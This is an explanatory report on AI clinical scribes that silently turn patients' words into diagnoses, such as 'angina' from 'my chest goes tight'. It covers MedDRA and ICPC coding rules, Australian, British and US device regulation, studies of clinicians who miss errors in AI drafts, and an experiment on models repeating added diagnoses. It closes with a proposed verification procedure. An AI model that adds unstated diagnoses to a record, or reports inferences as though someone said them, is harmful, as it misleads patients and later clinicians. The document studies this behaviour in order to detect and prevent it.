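The coders who attach standard terms to reports of side effects have faced the same temptation to infer for decades. They use MedDRA, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities, which regulators and drug companies use worldwide. A rule in its official manual, *MedDRA Term Selection: Points to Consider*, reads "Select terms for all reported information, do not add information" (quoted in full by Garmann, Samdal and colleagues, 2025, in *Strategies and Challenges in Coding Ambiguous Information Using MedDRA*).

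In the manual's own example, a report lists abdominal pain with raised amylase and lipase, two enzymes that leak from an injured pancreas. The coder must enter those three findings and may not enter pancreatitis, even though many doctors would immediately make that diagnosis. The evidence for pancreatitis is stronger than the evidence for an ulcer in Vachhani and colleagues' patient, and much stronger than the evidence for angina in someone whose chest goes tight now and then.

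The rule leaves diagnosis to the person who reports the event. According to *Introduction to MedDRA* (Sharma, 2021), the coder may not interpret the report or draw on other sources, but the reporter should give a specific diagnosis where possible. A doctor who has seen chest pain, breathlessness, sweating and changes on a heart tracing, for example, should report a heart attack, not four separate findings. The University of Alberta's *Coding Adverse Events with MedDRA* divides the work the same way for clinical trials. The coder gives "diarrhea and vomiting" two terms without assuming a diagnosis, and adds a third if the investigator has written "secondary to gastroenteritis". The coder sends a query to the trial site when wording is unclear, as with "lip sore", which could mean a painful lip or a sore on the lip.

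Coding is this strict because a safety database is meant to reveal patterns. If coders turn enzyme results into pancreatitis, they could create a false alarm about a drug. Vague terms also do damage, and Sharma lists "soft coding" among the important errors. Soft coding means choosing a term that is both less specific and less severe than the report, such as "rash" for a rash that doctors later diagnosed as Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a dangerous skin reaction. Restraint here means matching the report, whether it is mild or alarming.

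Even trained people find this difficult. Garmann and colleagues gave 11 deliberately awkward reports to 26 of the 33 coders in Norway's public sector. Only 36% of the 286 answers matched the standard that the researchers had agreed with a MedDRA trainer. In 30%, coders replaced one of several terms, while only 6% contained the full standard answer plus something unnecessary. One report, of "feeling down and moody" after starting a migraine medicine, was close to the words of the invented patient in this account. The standard terms included "depressed mood" and "mood swings", but not depression. One coder replaced "mood swings" with "affective disorder", which is a diagnosis.

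Another of the reports shows how taking words too literally can mislead. It described "worsening of low metabolism" together with a rise in thyroid antibodies. The standard term was "hypometabolism", but no coder chose it, and twenty chose "hypothyroidism", an underactive thyroid. Both patients and health workers in Norway use the original phrase, *lavt stoffskifte*, to mean an underactive thyroid, so the coders had added nothing, although their choice looks like over-formalisation in English. The mistake was arguably in the standard, which followed the English translation word by word.

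MedDRA's rule is also less strict about recording doubt than about diagnosis. When a reporter offers a provisional diagnosis, the manual's preferred option is to code both the diagnosis and the signs and symptoms, because the diagnosis may change but the symptoms will not. The diagnosis code doesn't show that the diagnosis is provisional. In one of the Norwegian tasks, a patient had bled into the brain after a fall or faint, and the reporter was "not sure if there was head trauma". The standard answer included "head injury". Only two of the 26 coders gave the complete standard answer. In the discussions afterwards, some argued that nobody should code uncertain information, while others feared losing something important. Following this practice in a clinical note would make uncertain information look certain. The harm is smaller in the safety database, because the symptoms stay beside the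 diagnosis and coders can record what the terms miss in a free-text narrative.

### Asking the patient instead

Coders who cannot infer can instead ask about an unclear phrase. *Validating a Framework for Coding Patient-Reported Health Information to the Medical Dictionary* (Brajovic, Blaser and colleagues, 2018) examined how the website PatientsLikeMe coded symptoms and side effects that members described in their own words. An expert at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed 3,234 of these codes and found 97% appropriate. The Norwegian figure is far lower, mainly because those researchers picked hard cases and had people code them from scratch, whereas the FDA expert judged existing codes.

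For the 95 entries that the expert could not assess, staff at PatientsLikeMe had relied on private messages or other text on the member's profile. "Loss of blood" became "rectal bleeding" after the member explained where the blood came from. "Shocked by electricity house" became a type of seizure. The patients had supplied the missing facts for both codes, which would look invented to anyone who saw only the original phrases. The site also told members when it had changed their wording and let them reject the change or keep the original.

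A scribe usually can't ask the patient what they meant, because it drafts its note after the conversation. An intake chatbot can ask, so there is little excuse for it to guess between "faint" and "spinning".

Software can at least be allowed to leave a patient's words uncoded. In *AskGLP1*, Xue, Somani and colleagues (2026) had a language model assign MedDRA terms to side effects that people described on Reddit and WebMD after taking weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic. A search program retrieved the ten closest terms, and the model could choose one or none, guided by the general principles of the MedDRA manual. "Food noise", a popular phrase for constant thoughts about eating, stayed uncoded in the user's own words. Human annotators agreed with the model's choice for 96 of 100 side effects, but they chose from the same ten candidates, so the test could miss cases where all ten were wrong.

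The same system also makes inferences and labels them as such. For 43% of the side effects on Reddit, the writer had not named a drug. If the forum was about only one ingredient, the system inferred that ingredient. Xue and colleagues stored the basis for each identification next to the result, so later researchers can exclude the inferred ones. A clinical note has no field for the basis of a diagnosis.

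The International Classification of Primary Care (ICPC), which family doctors in many countries use, comes closer to solving the problem for notes. It has separate entries for the patient's reason for coming and the doctor's diagnosis, so the record keeps both views. The reason should stay as close as possible to what the patient said, and the patient should be able to recognise it as a fair description. If a patient comes with a tight chest, the doctor records a chest symptom as the reason, even if the diagnosis is angina. If a patient comes "about my angina", the doctor records angina as the reason, even if the doctor doubts it.

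### Where the law draws the line

Regulators ask instead whether a product is a medical device. This depends largely on whether it records clinical opinions or forms them. Medical devices carry legal duties to show that they are safe and perform as intended.

Under current guidance from Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), a scribe is not a medical device if it only records, transcribes and translates a conversation into a written record and adds no clinical content beyond what the health professional explicitly stated. The guidance also treats summarising and filling in templates as administrative. A scribe is likely to be a medical device if it suggests diagnoses, treatments or investigations, or generates clinical conclusions.

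In one of the guidance's examples, coding software is not a device if it matches codes to clinical terms people explicitly used in the consultation and a health professional confirms each code. The TGA adds that such a product "does not deduce diagnoses or codes from any implicit information". That would allow a code for angina if the doctor said "angina", but not if the software inferred it from "tight".

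In *Software and AI compliance and reforms*, a set of slides from the TGA, Harradine classes basic editing to "standardise language" as permitted and adding unstated diagnoses as not permitted. Over-formalisation is hard to classify this way because it does both in a single word. Replacing a tight chest with "angina" looks like standardising language, but it also adds a new diagnosis.

The legal test concerns what the manufacturer intends the product to do, not each sentence the product writes. The TGA judges this from the product's design and marketing as well as the manufacturer's description, and a feature that suggests diagnoses still counts despite a disclaimer. Marketing alone can make a product a device. Two of the TGA's example scribes have identical functions, but one is a device because its maker claims that it guides diagnosis and improves patients' outcomes.

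An occasional unwanted "angina" would not obviously make a summarising tool a medical device, because the manufacturer never meant it to diagnose anything. Vendors can keep the administrative label by calling the word an error, but then they have to count it as one. If they instead defend it as valid clinical reasoning, as Vachhani and colleagues do for peptic ulcer disease, they are describing a product that generates diagnoses the doctor didn't state.

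A product that counts as a medical device can still be allowed on the market. The TGA exempts some decision-support software from registration if it only makes recommendations to a health professional, does not replace their judgement, does not analyse information from another medical device and displays how it arrived at the recommendation. Writing only "angina" in the history would fail the last condition, but "Consider angina: patient reports intermittent chest tightness" might meet it.

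The number of Australian scribes that cross the line is not yet public. The TGA asked suppliers for information on a voluntary basis. In July 2026, Harradine reported that the TGA was still reviewing their answers and that several developers had come forward to meet with it. The slides do not include product names or results.

Britain has started more cautiously than Australia. In its 2025 guidance, NHS England said that a scribe that only transcribes is probably not a medical device, but that one using generative AI to summarise probably is. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates devices in Britain, also considers the manufacturer's intended purpose. The difference from Australia matters in practice because nearly every ambient scribe summarises. Under the British approach, a vendor can't avoid the question of whether its product is a medical device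 by promising that it adds nothing.

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some medical software from device regulation. Software for keeping patient records can qualify if, among other conditions, its maker does not intend it to interpret or analyse them for diagnosis or treatment. Software that recommends a diagnosis can also qualify if clinicians can independently review the basis for the recommendation and the maker does not intend them to rely mainly on it. In its January 2026 guidance on decision support, the FDA relaxed its approach to software that offers a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, but guidance cannot remove the Act's requirement that clinicians can see the basis. A diagnosis that looks like part of the patient's history is hard to review because the reader has no reason to suspect that software recommended it.

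### "Tight chest" under each rule

Suppose the patient says only "my chest goes tight now and then", the doctor says nothing about the cause, and the draft reads "angina". Nobody appears to have applied each of the rules to this case, but their wording makes it fairly clear how most of them would apply.

| Rule | Treatment of "angina" | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Literal judge | Rejects it | Somebody says "angina" in the consultation |
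| Inference-aware judge | Probably accepts it if it thinks a clinician would | Details that point clearly to another cause |
| MedDRA manual | Forbids it; the coder enters chest tightness | The reporter gives angina as the diagnosis |
| ICPC reason for coming | Forbids it; the entry stays with the symptom | The patient comes "about my angina" |
| Australian device guidance | Treats deducing it as a device function, if the maker intends it | The doctor states the diagnosis |
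| US device law | Exempts the software only if the clinician can review the basis, among other conditions | The draft shows its reasons |

The inference-aware judge differs from the others, and its answer is also the least predictable. The inference is much more likely to be right in a hospital than in general practice, but the judge's instructions don't mention the setting. They also set no minimum probability, so a diagnosis with a 20% chance of being right may count as reasonable only because a careful doctor would want to rule it out.

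### Who asserts it, where, and with what mark?

If we set synonyms aside, the two sides agree on a good deal. Vachhani and colleagues do not defend invented allergies, and the MedDRA manual does not stop a doctor from diagnosing pancreatitis. They disagree about who may make the inference.

"Peptic ulcer disease" under Assessment claims both that the man has an ulcer and that his doctor thinks so. The symptoms and the ibuprofen are relevant to the first claim, but the evidence for the second is what the doctor said and did. Ordering a test for a bacterium that causes ulcers shows at most that the doctor suspected one. Vachhani and colleagues' standard is what "a trained clinician" would infer, and that clinician need not be the one who saw the patient. Under that standard, the doctor in the Australian trial whose scribe jumped to conclusions would have had no error to report, provided that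 the conclusions were medically reasonable.

The best argument a vendor can make for letting software draft a diagnosis is that the clinician reads and signs the note, and so adopts whatever is in it. This argument is sound when the clinician actually considers the diagnostic term, but weaker when the term looks like something the clinician has already said. Physicians in the network that Aslim and colleagues studied left most of the AI-written text they accepted unchanged, and ordinary drafts don't mark which parts need a decision and which need only a glance.

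Much like a MedDRA coder, a drafting model works from somebody else's words and cannot examine the patient, which favours restraint. But the model's draft goes within minutes to a doctor who was in the room and can correct it, whereas the coder's work goes into a database far from the bedside. That is a reason to let the model suggest more than a coder may, as long as the doctor can tell which parts are suggestions.

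The section in which an inference appears matters almost as much. Readers expect judgement in the assessment, but they may take an inferred diagnosis in the history for something the patient reported, or one in the examination for a clinical finding. Vachhani and colleagues' second judge looks for supporting evidence in all four sections, which is how it connected the penicillin allergy to the treatment plan. But none of its five steps checks whether a claim is in the right section, so it could accept "angina" in the history because the assessment mentions a suspicion of it.

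Writing "chest tightness now and then; angina possible" instead of "angina" takes only a few more words, and it keeps the symptom on record in case the diagnosis turns out to be wrong. The MedDRA manual asks for both the symptom and the possible diagnosis for this reason. But if software hedges everything, doctors will stop noticing the word "possible". This is a reason to mark only the conclusions the software has drawn itself, and to leave a plainly stated diagnosis alone.

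The law may discourage vendors from labelling inferences. A scribe that prints "Suggested diagnosis: angina" is visibly performing a device function, while one that writes "angina" in the history without a label makes the same inference but still looks like a tool for summarising conversations. The Australian guidance does not excuse the second product if the inference is intended, but somebody would have to compare its notes with the conversations to detect the inference.

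## What happens to an inferred term once it is in the record?

The clinician who signs a note can compare it with the conversation, at least from memory, but later readers usually have only the note. We can follow a term from one reader to the next using an example that Fox and colleagues wrote to instruct an LLM judge.

A patient has had chest pain for a while, "maybe a year", and has never had any heart tests. To find the cause, the doctor wants a heart tracing that day and "probably a stress test", which records the heart during exercise. The note records a "12-month history of stable angina", repeats stable angina as the assessment and lists both tests as ordered. Stable angina comes on predictably, usually with exertion, and the patient has described no such pattern.

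### The clinician who signs

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes a 2025 experiment in which Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted replies to patients' messages to see whether doctors would catch them. Twenty primary-care physicians reviewed 18 drafts, four of which contained errors. One misspelled a medicine's name, and one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines. Another missed the urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the last mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

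At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and only one physician corrected all four. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 sound drafts may have made the physicians less watchful.

Between seven and nine physicians sent each faulty draft without changing a word. Since at least 13 missed each error, at least four must have edited the draft and still left the error in. This is a problem for hospitals that use editing as a sign of careful review. Taylor and colleagues recommend tracking how much physicians edit to spot changes in vigilance. Physicians in their pilot left 14.9% of 960 notes untouched, but edits to the rest don't show that anyone checked the diagnosis.

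The experiment is an imperfect guide to visit notes, because a doctor answering a message has not spoken with the patient immediately beforehand. The errors were also mostly wrong facts or missing warnings. The stomach bug comes closest to a plausible wrong diagnosis, and only five of the 20 physicians flagged it.

In a newer study, reviewers also had the source text. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, had three clinicians edit AI summaries of consultations and hospital stays in 75 reviews. Without help, the clinicians removed or rewrote 47% of the sentences that the source did not support. They removed or rewrote 56% when software highlighted suspect sentences and possible omissions, but they edited highlighted and unhighlighted errors at similar rates, so the highlights may not explain the difference.

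About half of the unsupported sentences therefore survived, even though each review took about 11 minutes. The true detection rate could be higher or lower than the editing rate, because a language model decided which sentences were unsupported and one clinician rewrote most summaries from scratch, which would remove errors that nobody had noticed. All three clinicians also co-wrote the paper.

Review can work much better with other kinds of error. *For the record*, a 2026 review of voice technology in clinical documentation, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Many mishearings probably produce nonsensical phrases, which a reader can spot without remembering the visit.

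Even a clinician who notices an inferred term may not remove every mention of it. Fox and colleagues mapped 1,791 facts in corrected clinical notes and found 32% of them in more than one place. When they tried to delete every trace of a fact, 55 of 126 attempts failed, mostly because a mention remained or the note no longer read naturally. A doctor who deletes "stable angina" from the assessment could easily leave it in the history.

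### Why a likely term is easy to miss

A doctor would notice "leprosy" in a note about chest pain, but an inferred "stable angina" fits the symptom, the tests and probably the doctor's own suspicion, so the doctor can easily remember it as something that came up in the conversation. Checking it is also tedious, because the doctor would have to search the whole transcript to confirm that nobody said it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to software more when its output is harder to verify independently.

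The doctor and the model may also make the same mistake for the same reason. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that a second reader improves safety only if it does not fail on the same cases as the first. The paper is about AI checking clinicians, but the argument applies equally to clinicians checking AI. If Rana's results with forbidden words carry over to notes, doctors may be least inclined to question the same terms that are hardest to keep out of a draft.

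An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that half of all consultations strongly suggest a particular diagnosis. In those, the model adds the diagnosis 20% of the time and the doctor misses 80% of the additions. In the other half, the model adds one 2% of the time and the doctor misses 20%. On average, the model adds a diagnosis in 11% of notes, and the average of the doctor's two miss rates is 50%. Multiplying those averages gives an estimate that 5.5% of signed notes will contain an unsupported diagnosis. The true figure is 8.2%, about 50% higher, because the model adds most of the diagnoses where the doctor is least likely to notice them.

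No study cited here has measured whether reviewers miss plausible additions more often than absurd ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes it as plausible that fluent, confident language makes people trust AI too much, but the studies it identified had not tested this directly.

The same review describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms beside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. A wrong suggestion can therefore sway specialists who have the evidence in front of them. But these suggestions were categories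 on a rating scale, not prose, and the experiment did not compare plausible errors with absurd ones.

### The next clinician

If the doctor signs the note, a colleague who opens it six months later will see "stable angina" as the doctor's diagnosis. The colleague may treat the patient for angina or stop looking for another cause of the pain.

Physicians in Taylor and colleagues' pilot rated the potential harm of each error they found in a draft on a scale from 0 to 5, assuming nobody corrected it. The false diagnosis of diabetes scored 4, and the unsupported history of osteoporosis scored 3. Another draft listed a spouse's anxiety medicine as the patient's, which could lead a later reader to infer an anxiety disorder. Taylor and colleagues do not report any consequences for these patients.

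Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang (2025), in *Beyond human ears*, describe cases in which older speech-recognition software put errors in the record that harmed patients. In one case, "normal vascular flow" became "no vascular flow", and the patient had an unnecessary procedure. In another, confusion over the location of a tumour led to surgery on the wrong site. Neither error was an inference, but "no vascular flow" is as fluent as "stable angina", and clinicians acted on it.

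A randomised trial offers some evidence that clinicians do not simply adopt what AI tells them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot called PreA. A classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart, and there was no significant difference in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. But a comparison of whole groups can miss an occasional wrong diagnosis. These doctors were also seeing the patients themselves, whereas a colleague who reads "stable angina" in an old note may have no reason to ask about it again.

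### Coders and insurers

A coder is unlikely to catch an inferred term. Even under MedDRA's strict rule, the coder enters a diagnosis that a doctor has reported, and has no reason to doubt that the doctor made the diagnosis in a signed note. An inferred diagnosis could also reach a billing code or an insurer's file, although none of the studies cited here followed one that far.

### The patient

The patient was also at the consultation and may be the first to object to "stable angina". But they may just as easily conclude that the doctor has found heart disease. If they ask a chatbot to explain the note, it converts the wording again, this time from clinical terms back to everyday ones.

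*Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* (2026) tested patient-friendly summaries by replacing terms in radiology reports and checking whether the summaries reflected the changes. GPT-5-mini missed 22.3% of changes to words that express confidence, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed 19.6%. They missed 8.1% and 11.7%, respectively, of changes to the names of diseases and abnormalities. Both models missed more than half of the changes involving "suspicious", which in radiology often signals possible cancer.

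These summaries were more likely to give the disease correctly than the uncertainty about it. If the same happens with visit notes, a clinician who writes "possible angina" cannot assume that the patient will see the word "possible".

The term can also return to the record through the patient. Someone who has read "stable angina" in their notes may tell the next doctor, "I've got angina." The scribe at that visit can record the statement faithfully, so checking the note against the new transcript won't show that the term was originally inferred. Patients' reports of a "minor stroke" arose in much the same way.

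### Another model

A model can also carry the term forward. Because Abridge's model reads earlier notes too, "stable angina" could appear in the next draft even if nobody mentions the heart.

Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, measured how often models pass on a doubtful diagnosis that another model has added. They used records of 300 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III, an older release of the US hospital collection used in the paraphrasing experiment. For each admission, they chose a diagnosis that did not appear in the record, either a "related" one that often occurs alongside the patient's main illness or an "unrelated" one that rarely does.

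Qwen3.8-27B reworded one passage of the record without changing its meaning to create the control version. It then created a second version by adding the chosen diagnosis to the reworded passage as an open possibility, which was the only difference between the two. Another model read each version and wrote the part of the discharge summary that describes the hospital stay.

For each pair of summaries, let m⁺ be 1 if the summary of the altered record mentions the added diagnosis, and 0 if it does not. Define m in the same way for the control summary. The propagation rate is the average of m⁺(1 − m), so a pair counts only if the summary of the altered record mentions the diagnosis and the control summary does not.

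| Model that wrote the summary | Related diagnoses repeated | Unrelated diagnoses repeated | Accuracy on original records (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 31.2% | 23.9% | 2.72 |
| Gemma 4 26B (main model) | 24.6% | 16.1% | 2.66 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 6.2% | 6.5% | 2.48 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 10.2% | 6.0% | 2.35 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9.7% | 7.3% | 2.28 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 5.8% | 2.5% | 1.92 |

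The difference between related and unrelated diagnoses was not statistically significant for the main model. The two models rated most accurate repeated the most added diagnoses, perhaps because their summaries were more thorough. But Llama 4 Scout ranked third for accuracy and repeated few, so capability explains only part of the variation between models, if any.

When summaries repeated a diagnosis, they almost always kept it as a possibility. In each set of results, at most 0.6% of pairs had a summary that stated it as confirmed. The prompt had told the models to write only from the notes and keep every hedge, so a model that repeated "possible pneumonia" from the record spread the error by following its instructions.

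Standard quality scores barely differed between the altered and control summaries. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci made 70 comparisons of wording and rated quality, and only two showed a detectable difference, both tiny. With the 95% intervals they used, three or four such differences would be expected by chance alone. A hospital that monitored its summaries with these scores would probably not notice the added diagnoses.

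A clinician among the authors then reviewed 24 pairs from the main model without knowing which summary came from the altered record. The clinician agreed with the automatic evaluator about propagation in 22 pairs, but judged only 14 of the 24 additions to be overcalls, meaning open diagnoses that the record did not support. Most of the others were reasonable given the record. One likely reason is that the search for absent diagnoses relied on official disease names and listed synonyms, so it could miss a condition that the notes described differently. The 24.6% and 16.1% therefore measure how often added diagnoses reappeared, and many of those diagnoses may not have been errors.

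Seven of the 14 genuine overcalls reappeared in the summaries. The researchers had chosen the sample so that half the pairs showed propagation, so this proportion does not estimate the usual rate. The clinician thought that five of the seven were likely to prompt unnecessary tests or change the patient's care, even though all of them were still marked as possible.

The experiment's main limit here is that every added diagnosis was hedged, while a silent inference is not. A model that preserves the record's level of certainty would report "stable angina" as a fact, so the 0.6% figure is not reassuring. It is harder to predict how often a model would repeat the term. An established diagnosis belongs in a hospital summary more than a possible one does. But a silent inference may be a single word, and when Nemotron wrote shorter additions, typically five or six words instead of 16, the main model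 repeated only 10.2% of the related diagnoses and 8.3% of the unrelated ones.

In a second experiment, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci tested the effect of AI-written notes accumulating in a record by inserting AI summaries of earlier notes until these made up between 5% and 50% of the text. At 50%, the main model's summaries of the record scored 0.47 points lower for accuracy, on a five-point scale, than its summaries of records with the same amount of text copied from human notes. Having a model reword the copied notes had almost no effect, so the loss came from the content of the AI summaries, not their style. The loss was modest, at about half the normal variation between two runs of the same model.

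Both experiments covered a single round of reading and writing, but a real record grows with every visit. "Stable angina" could eventually appear in several signed notes, and a reader might take each note as independent support for a diagnosis that came from one draft.

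## What would a check for silent inference look like?

The best time to catch an inferred "stable angina" is before anyone signs the note, when the software still has the transcript and the patient may still be in the room. A check at that point could compare every statement in the draft with what people said and replace any that go beyond it. Developers have built several parts of the procedure proposed below, but no product or study cited here combines them all.

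### The procedure

The check applies the containment test to one claim at a time and keeps the patient's exact words throughout.

```
words    = transcript, numbered by sentence, with speaker labels
measured = readings and examination findings from this visit

for each claim in split(draft_note):
    support = passages in words or measured that back the claim
    if support is empty or is not an exact copy:
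        remove the claim
        if that empties a field, mark it "not documented"
        continue
    for option in [claim, plainer terms, speaker's own words]:
        if option adds nothing to support on specificity,
               certainty, polarity, source, time or quantity
           and support entails option:
            write option, linked to support
            stop trying options
    if the original claim failed because it is a conclusion:
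        offer it under "Inferences", with its author and basis
    if support has two readings that could change care:
        ask the patient, without suggesting an answer
```

Splitting a note into separate claims matters because one phrase can hold several. In Fox and colleagues' example, "12-month history of stable angina" includes a duration, a diagnosis and a predictable pattern. The patient's "maybe a year" supports only the duration, and is less definite than "12-month".

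Xue and colleagues have already linked claims to evidence in online posts about weight-loss drugs. They gave the model each post as numbered sentences and told it to return each side effect in the writer's own words, with the numbers of the sentences that supported it. The prompt gave examples of rewording to avoid, such as writing "fatigue" for "dragging" or "diarrhea" for "the runs". A program then confirmed that the copied words appeared in the cited sentences. A clinical version would also need speaker labels.

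In principle, the entailment test alone would be enough, since the patient's words don't entail a term that adds certainty or a measurement. But a result of "not supported" would leave the clinician to work out what was wrong, whereas the separate comparisons each point to a different repair. If the draft is too certain, the software can add "possible". If it has the wrong source, the software can move the claim to another section.

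This loop starts from the note, so it can't find anything the note left out. In their companion paper, Fox and colleagues suggest that a judge asked "is anything missing?" does badly because an omission leaves no text to point to. Their remedy is to list the facts in the transcript first, then check whether the note contains each one. A complete check would include both this loop and the one that starts from the note.

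### The invented patient again

Suppose the consultation contained only the invented patient's words, nobody took any measurements, and a scribe drafted five claims.

| Draft | Patient's words | What the draft adds | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthostatic hypotension | "dizzy when I stand up" | A specific finding and a measurement | Dizziness on standing |
| Intermittent angina | "my chest goes tight now and then" | A cause | Intermittent chest tightness |
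| Depression | "pretty down since my dad died" | A diagnosis | Low mood since father's death |
| Father deceased | "my dad died" | Nothing | Father deceased |
| Afebrile | "I don't think I've had a fever" | Certainty, a measurement and a different time | Does not think they have had a fever |

The check should accept "Father deceased". A strict checker might object that "dad" could mean a stepfather, which would matter for inherited disease but not for an account of grief. If the check raised objections like that in every note, clinicians would soon stop reading the objections.

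"Afebrile" takes the most attempts to replace. "No fever" and "denies fever" both leave out the patient's doubt, so the check uses wording close to the original sentence. It also marks the temperature field "not documented" and suggests asking the patient, "Have you taken your temperature?"

Now suppose the doctor had added, "I'd like a heart tracing, in case this is angina." The history would stay the same, and the separate field would read:

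> **Inferences:** Possible angina. Raised by the doctor at this visit because of intermittent chest tightness. Heart tracing planned.

If the software alone had inferred angina, the entry would have to read "Suggested by software, not confirmed", and the doctor would accept or delete it before signing. A sensible default would be to show only the conclusions that a clinician voiced. Otherwise this short history would produce three software suggestions, and a busy doctor might accept or dismiss them all at once.

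The check makes the note longer. The five draft entries contain 8 words, and their replacements contain 21. An ordinary note would grow much less because this draft was designed to fail, and the patient's words can be kept behind a link. Still, "afebrile" is quicker to read than its replacement. The extra words are justified where they record doubt or a source that the next clinician needs, and the check should leave harmless short terms alone.

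Parts of this procedure are already in use. Abridge links its drafts to the speech they came from and filters them for unsupported claims, and ICPC records the patient's reason for the visit separately from the doctor's diagnosis. The fallback from a clinical term to a plainer one, and a field that names who made each inference, are proposals for scribes.

### Where should the terms come from?

A model that writes freely can produce terms that don't exist. Developers often prevent this by restricting the model to an approved list. *An Agentic Model Context Protocol Framework for Medical Concept Standardization* (2025), for example, describes a system that requires the model to look up concept identifiers in a public vocabulary instead of inventing them.

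A lookup can confirm that a term exists, but not that the patient's words support it. In *Synthetic Hospital* (2026), a benchmark of artificial patient records, a language model suggests diagnosis codes, and a program looks each one up in the official US table of 97,584 codes. The program accepts a code if it exists and is valid for billing, which settled 83.2% of 53,746 mentions. For the rest, the program compared the name of the diagnosis with the descriptions in the table, and it left 5.0% uncoded. But the lookup doesn't compare the code's description with the diagnosis, so a valid code for the wrong disease would pass.

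An approved list for patients' language would therefore need to record how each pair of terms is related. *SatIR* (2026), a system that matches patients to clinical trials, has a prompt for identifying this relationship. One step picks the best SNOMED CT concept for a diagnosis in a patient's note, or returns nothing if none fits. Another then judges whether the concept means the same thing as the diagnosis, is broader, or is at least medically related. Under the containment test, a concept with the same or a broader meaning passes because it adds nothing, but one that is only related, as angina is to chest tightness, should fail.

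A list also can't settle every case in advance. "Angina" can be a faithful report or an inference, so its entry would need a condition such as "only if somebody names it".

### Letting the answer be "none"

A prompt can force an inference by giving the model no way to decline. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) includes a fallback prompt in which the model sees up to 40 sample concept names and must map a patient's symptom to one. If nothing matches exactly, the model must return "the closest medical equivalent" in under six words, without explanation. Given "thinking too much", it would have to return a medical term, and nothing in the answer would show how poor the match was.

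Xue and colleagues allowed "none" as an answer. They also told the model not to "add, infer or upgrade information", explaining that "a symptom is not a diagnosis". A total of 93.8% of the side effects and reasons for taking a drug received a standard term.

Offering the model 20 candidates instead of ten hardly changed its choices. It picked one of the extra ten in 3.4% of 1,000 trial cases, and even two identical runs disagreed in 3.2%. But a short list can still lack the right term. For the reasons people gave for taking a drug, annotators who saw the same ten candidates agreed with the model 89% of the time, and accuracy fell to 81% when the researchers also counted concepts missing from the candidates as errors. A check should therefore treat "none" as a sign that the list may be incomplete, and somebody should review the phrases that get this answer.

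### Leaving a field blank

A form with only "yes" and "no" has no correct option when nobody raised the subject. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (Murin, 2026) used a third value, "not documented", for 17 items in US hospital discharge summaries and compared three prompts that asked for the same information in different ways.

The models' answers agreed only moderately across prompts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the median was 0.69 for a small version of GPT-5.4 and 0.68 for the full version. When Murin merged "no" with "not documented", most of the disagreement disappeared. The models were fairly consistent about whether a problem was recorded as present in a note, but much less consistent about whether it was recorded as absent or not mentioned.

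A check on clinical notes needs a third value, "not documented", to distinguish "no allergies" from "nobody asked", and the prompt has to define that value carefully. One of Murin's prompts often gave different answers from the other two, such as "no" where they gave "not documented". After two rounds of automatic rewriting, the disagreements that Murin had targeted fell from 547 to 75. However, no person had labelled the notes, so all three prompts could have agreed on wrong answers.

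A check should also keep the software from inventing entries for blank fields. The scribes that Fox and colleagues tested sometimes invented a missing name or sex, although the researchers didn't count how often the products flagged the gap instead. To avoid this, a developer could have a program, rather than the model, print "not documented" in every field that has no linked evidence.

### Fixed rules or a second model?

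Fixed rules are better for anything a program can match exactly, such as quotations, numbers and speaker labels. A program can also look for "maybe", "I think" and "might" in the evidence and, if it finds them, require some sign of doubt in the claim. The program gives the same answer every time, and anyone can read its rules.

Rules can also leave a case unlabelled. *CONTEXT-PCa* (Huang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned study of prostate scans in which some cases will have neither a biopsy result nor a usable score. A program will label such a case negative if the report contains a phrase such as "no suspicious lesion", unless other patterns detect wording that expresses diagnostic uncertainty. The researchers will exclude any case that no rule covers.

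But rules work poorly for checking meaning. No word list can establish whether "I came over all funny" supports "presyncope" (a feeling of being about to faint). A program that looks for "might" would also wrongly treat the word as a sign of doubt in "I might as well tell you, I've had a fever". In Xue and colleagues' tests of a question-answering tool built on their data, most of the few seriously wrong answers passed the automatic checks because the tool had counted the wrong thing accurately.

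The entailment step therefore needs a second model, preferably from a different developer so that it is less likely to share the first one's tendencies. It should receive one claim and its evidence at a time and answer narrow questions, such as whether the claim names a cause that the evidence doesn't, or implies that somebody took a measurement. A general request to find errors leaves the model to decide what counts as an error, and Fox and colleagues found that this standard can change the result almost completely. The rules should run first because they take little compute, and the model should not be able to overrule them on whether a quotation exists.

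Even a good second model shouldn't be allowed to approve an inference as a fact. If both models infer that the patient probably has angina, the claim still belongs under Inferences, because neither the patient nor the doctor said so.

### Reading the note back to the patient

Only the patient can confirm what "dizzy" meant, so a clinician or an intake chatbot could read the note back before the visit ends. The software should put the clinical term into plain words, because the patient would agree with a repeat of their own words whatever the note contained. If the patient heard "I've written that your blood pressure drops when you stand up," they could reply that nobody has measured it.

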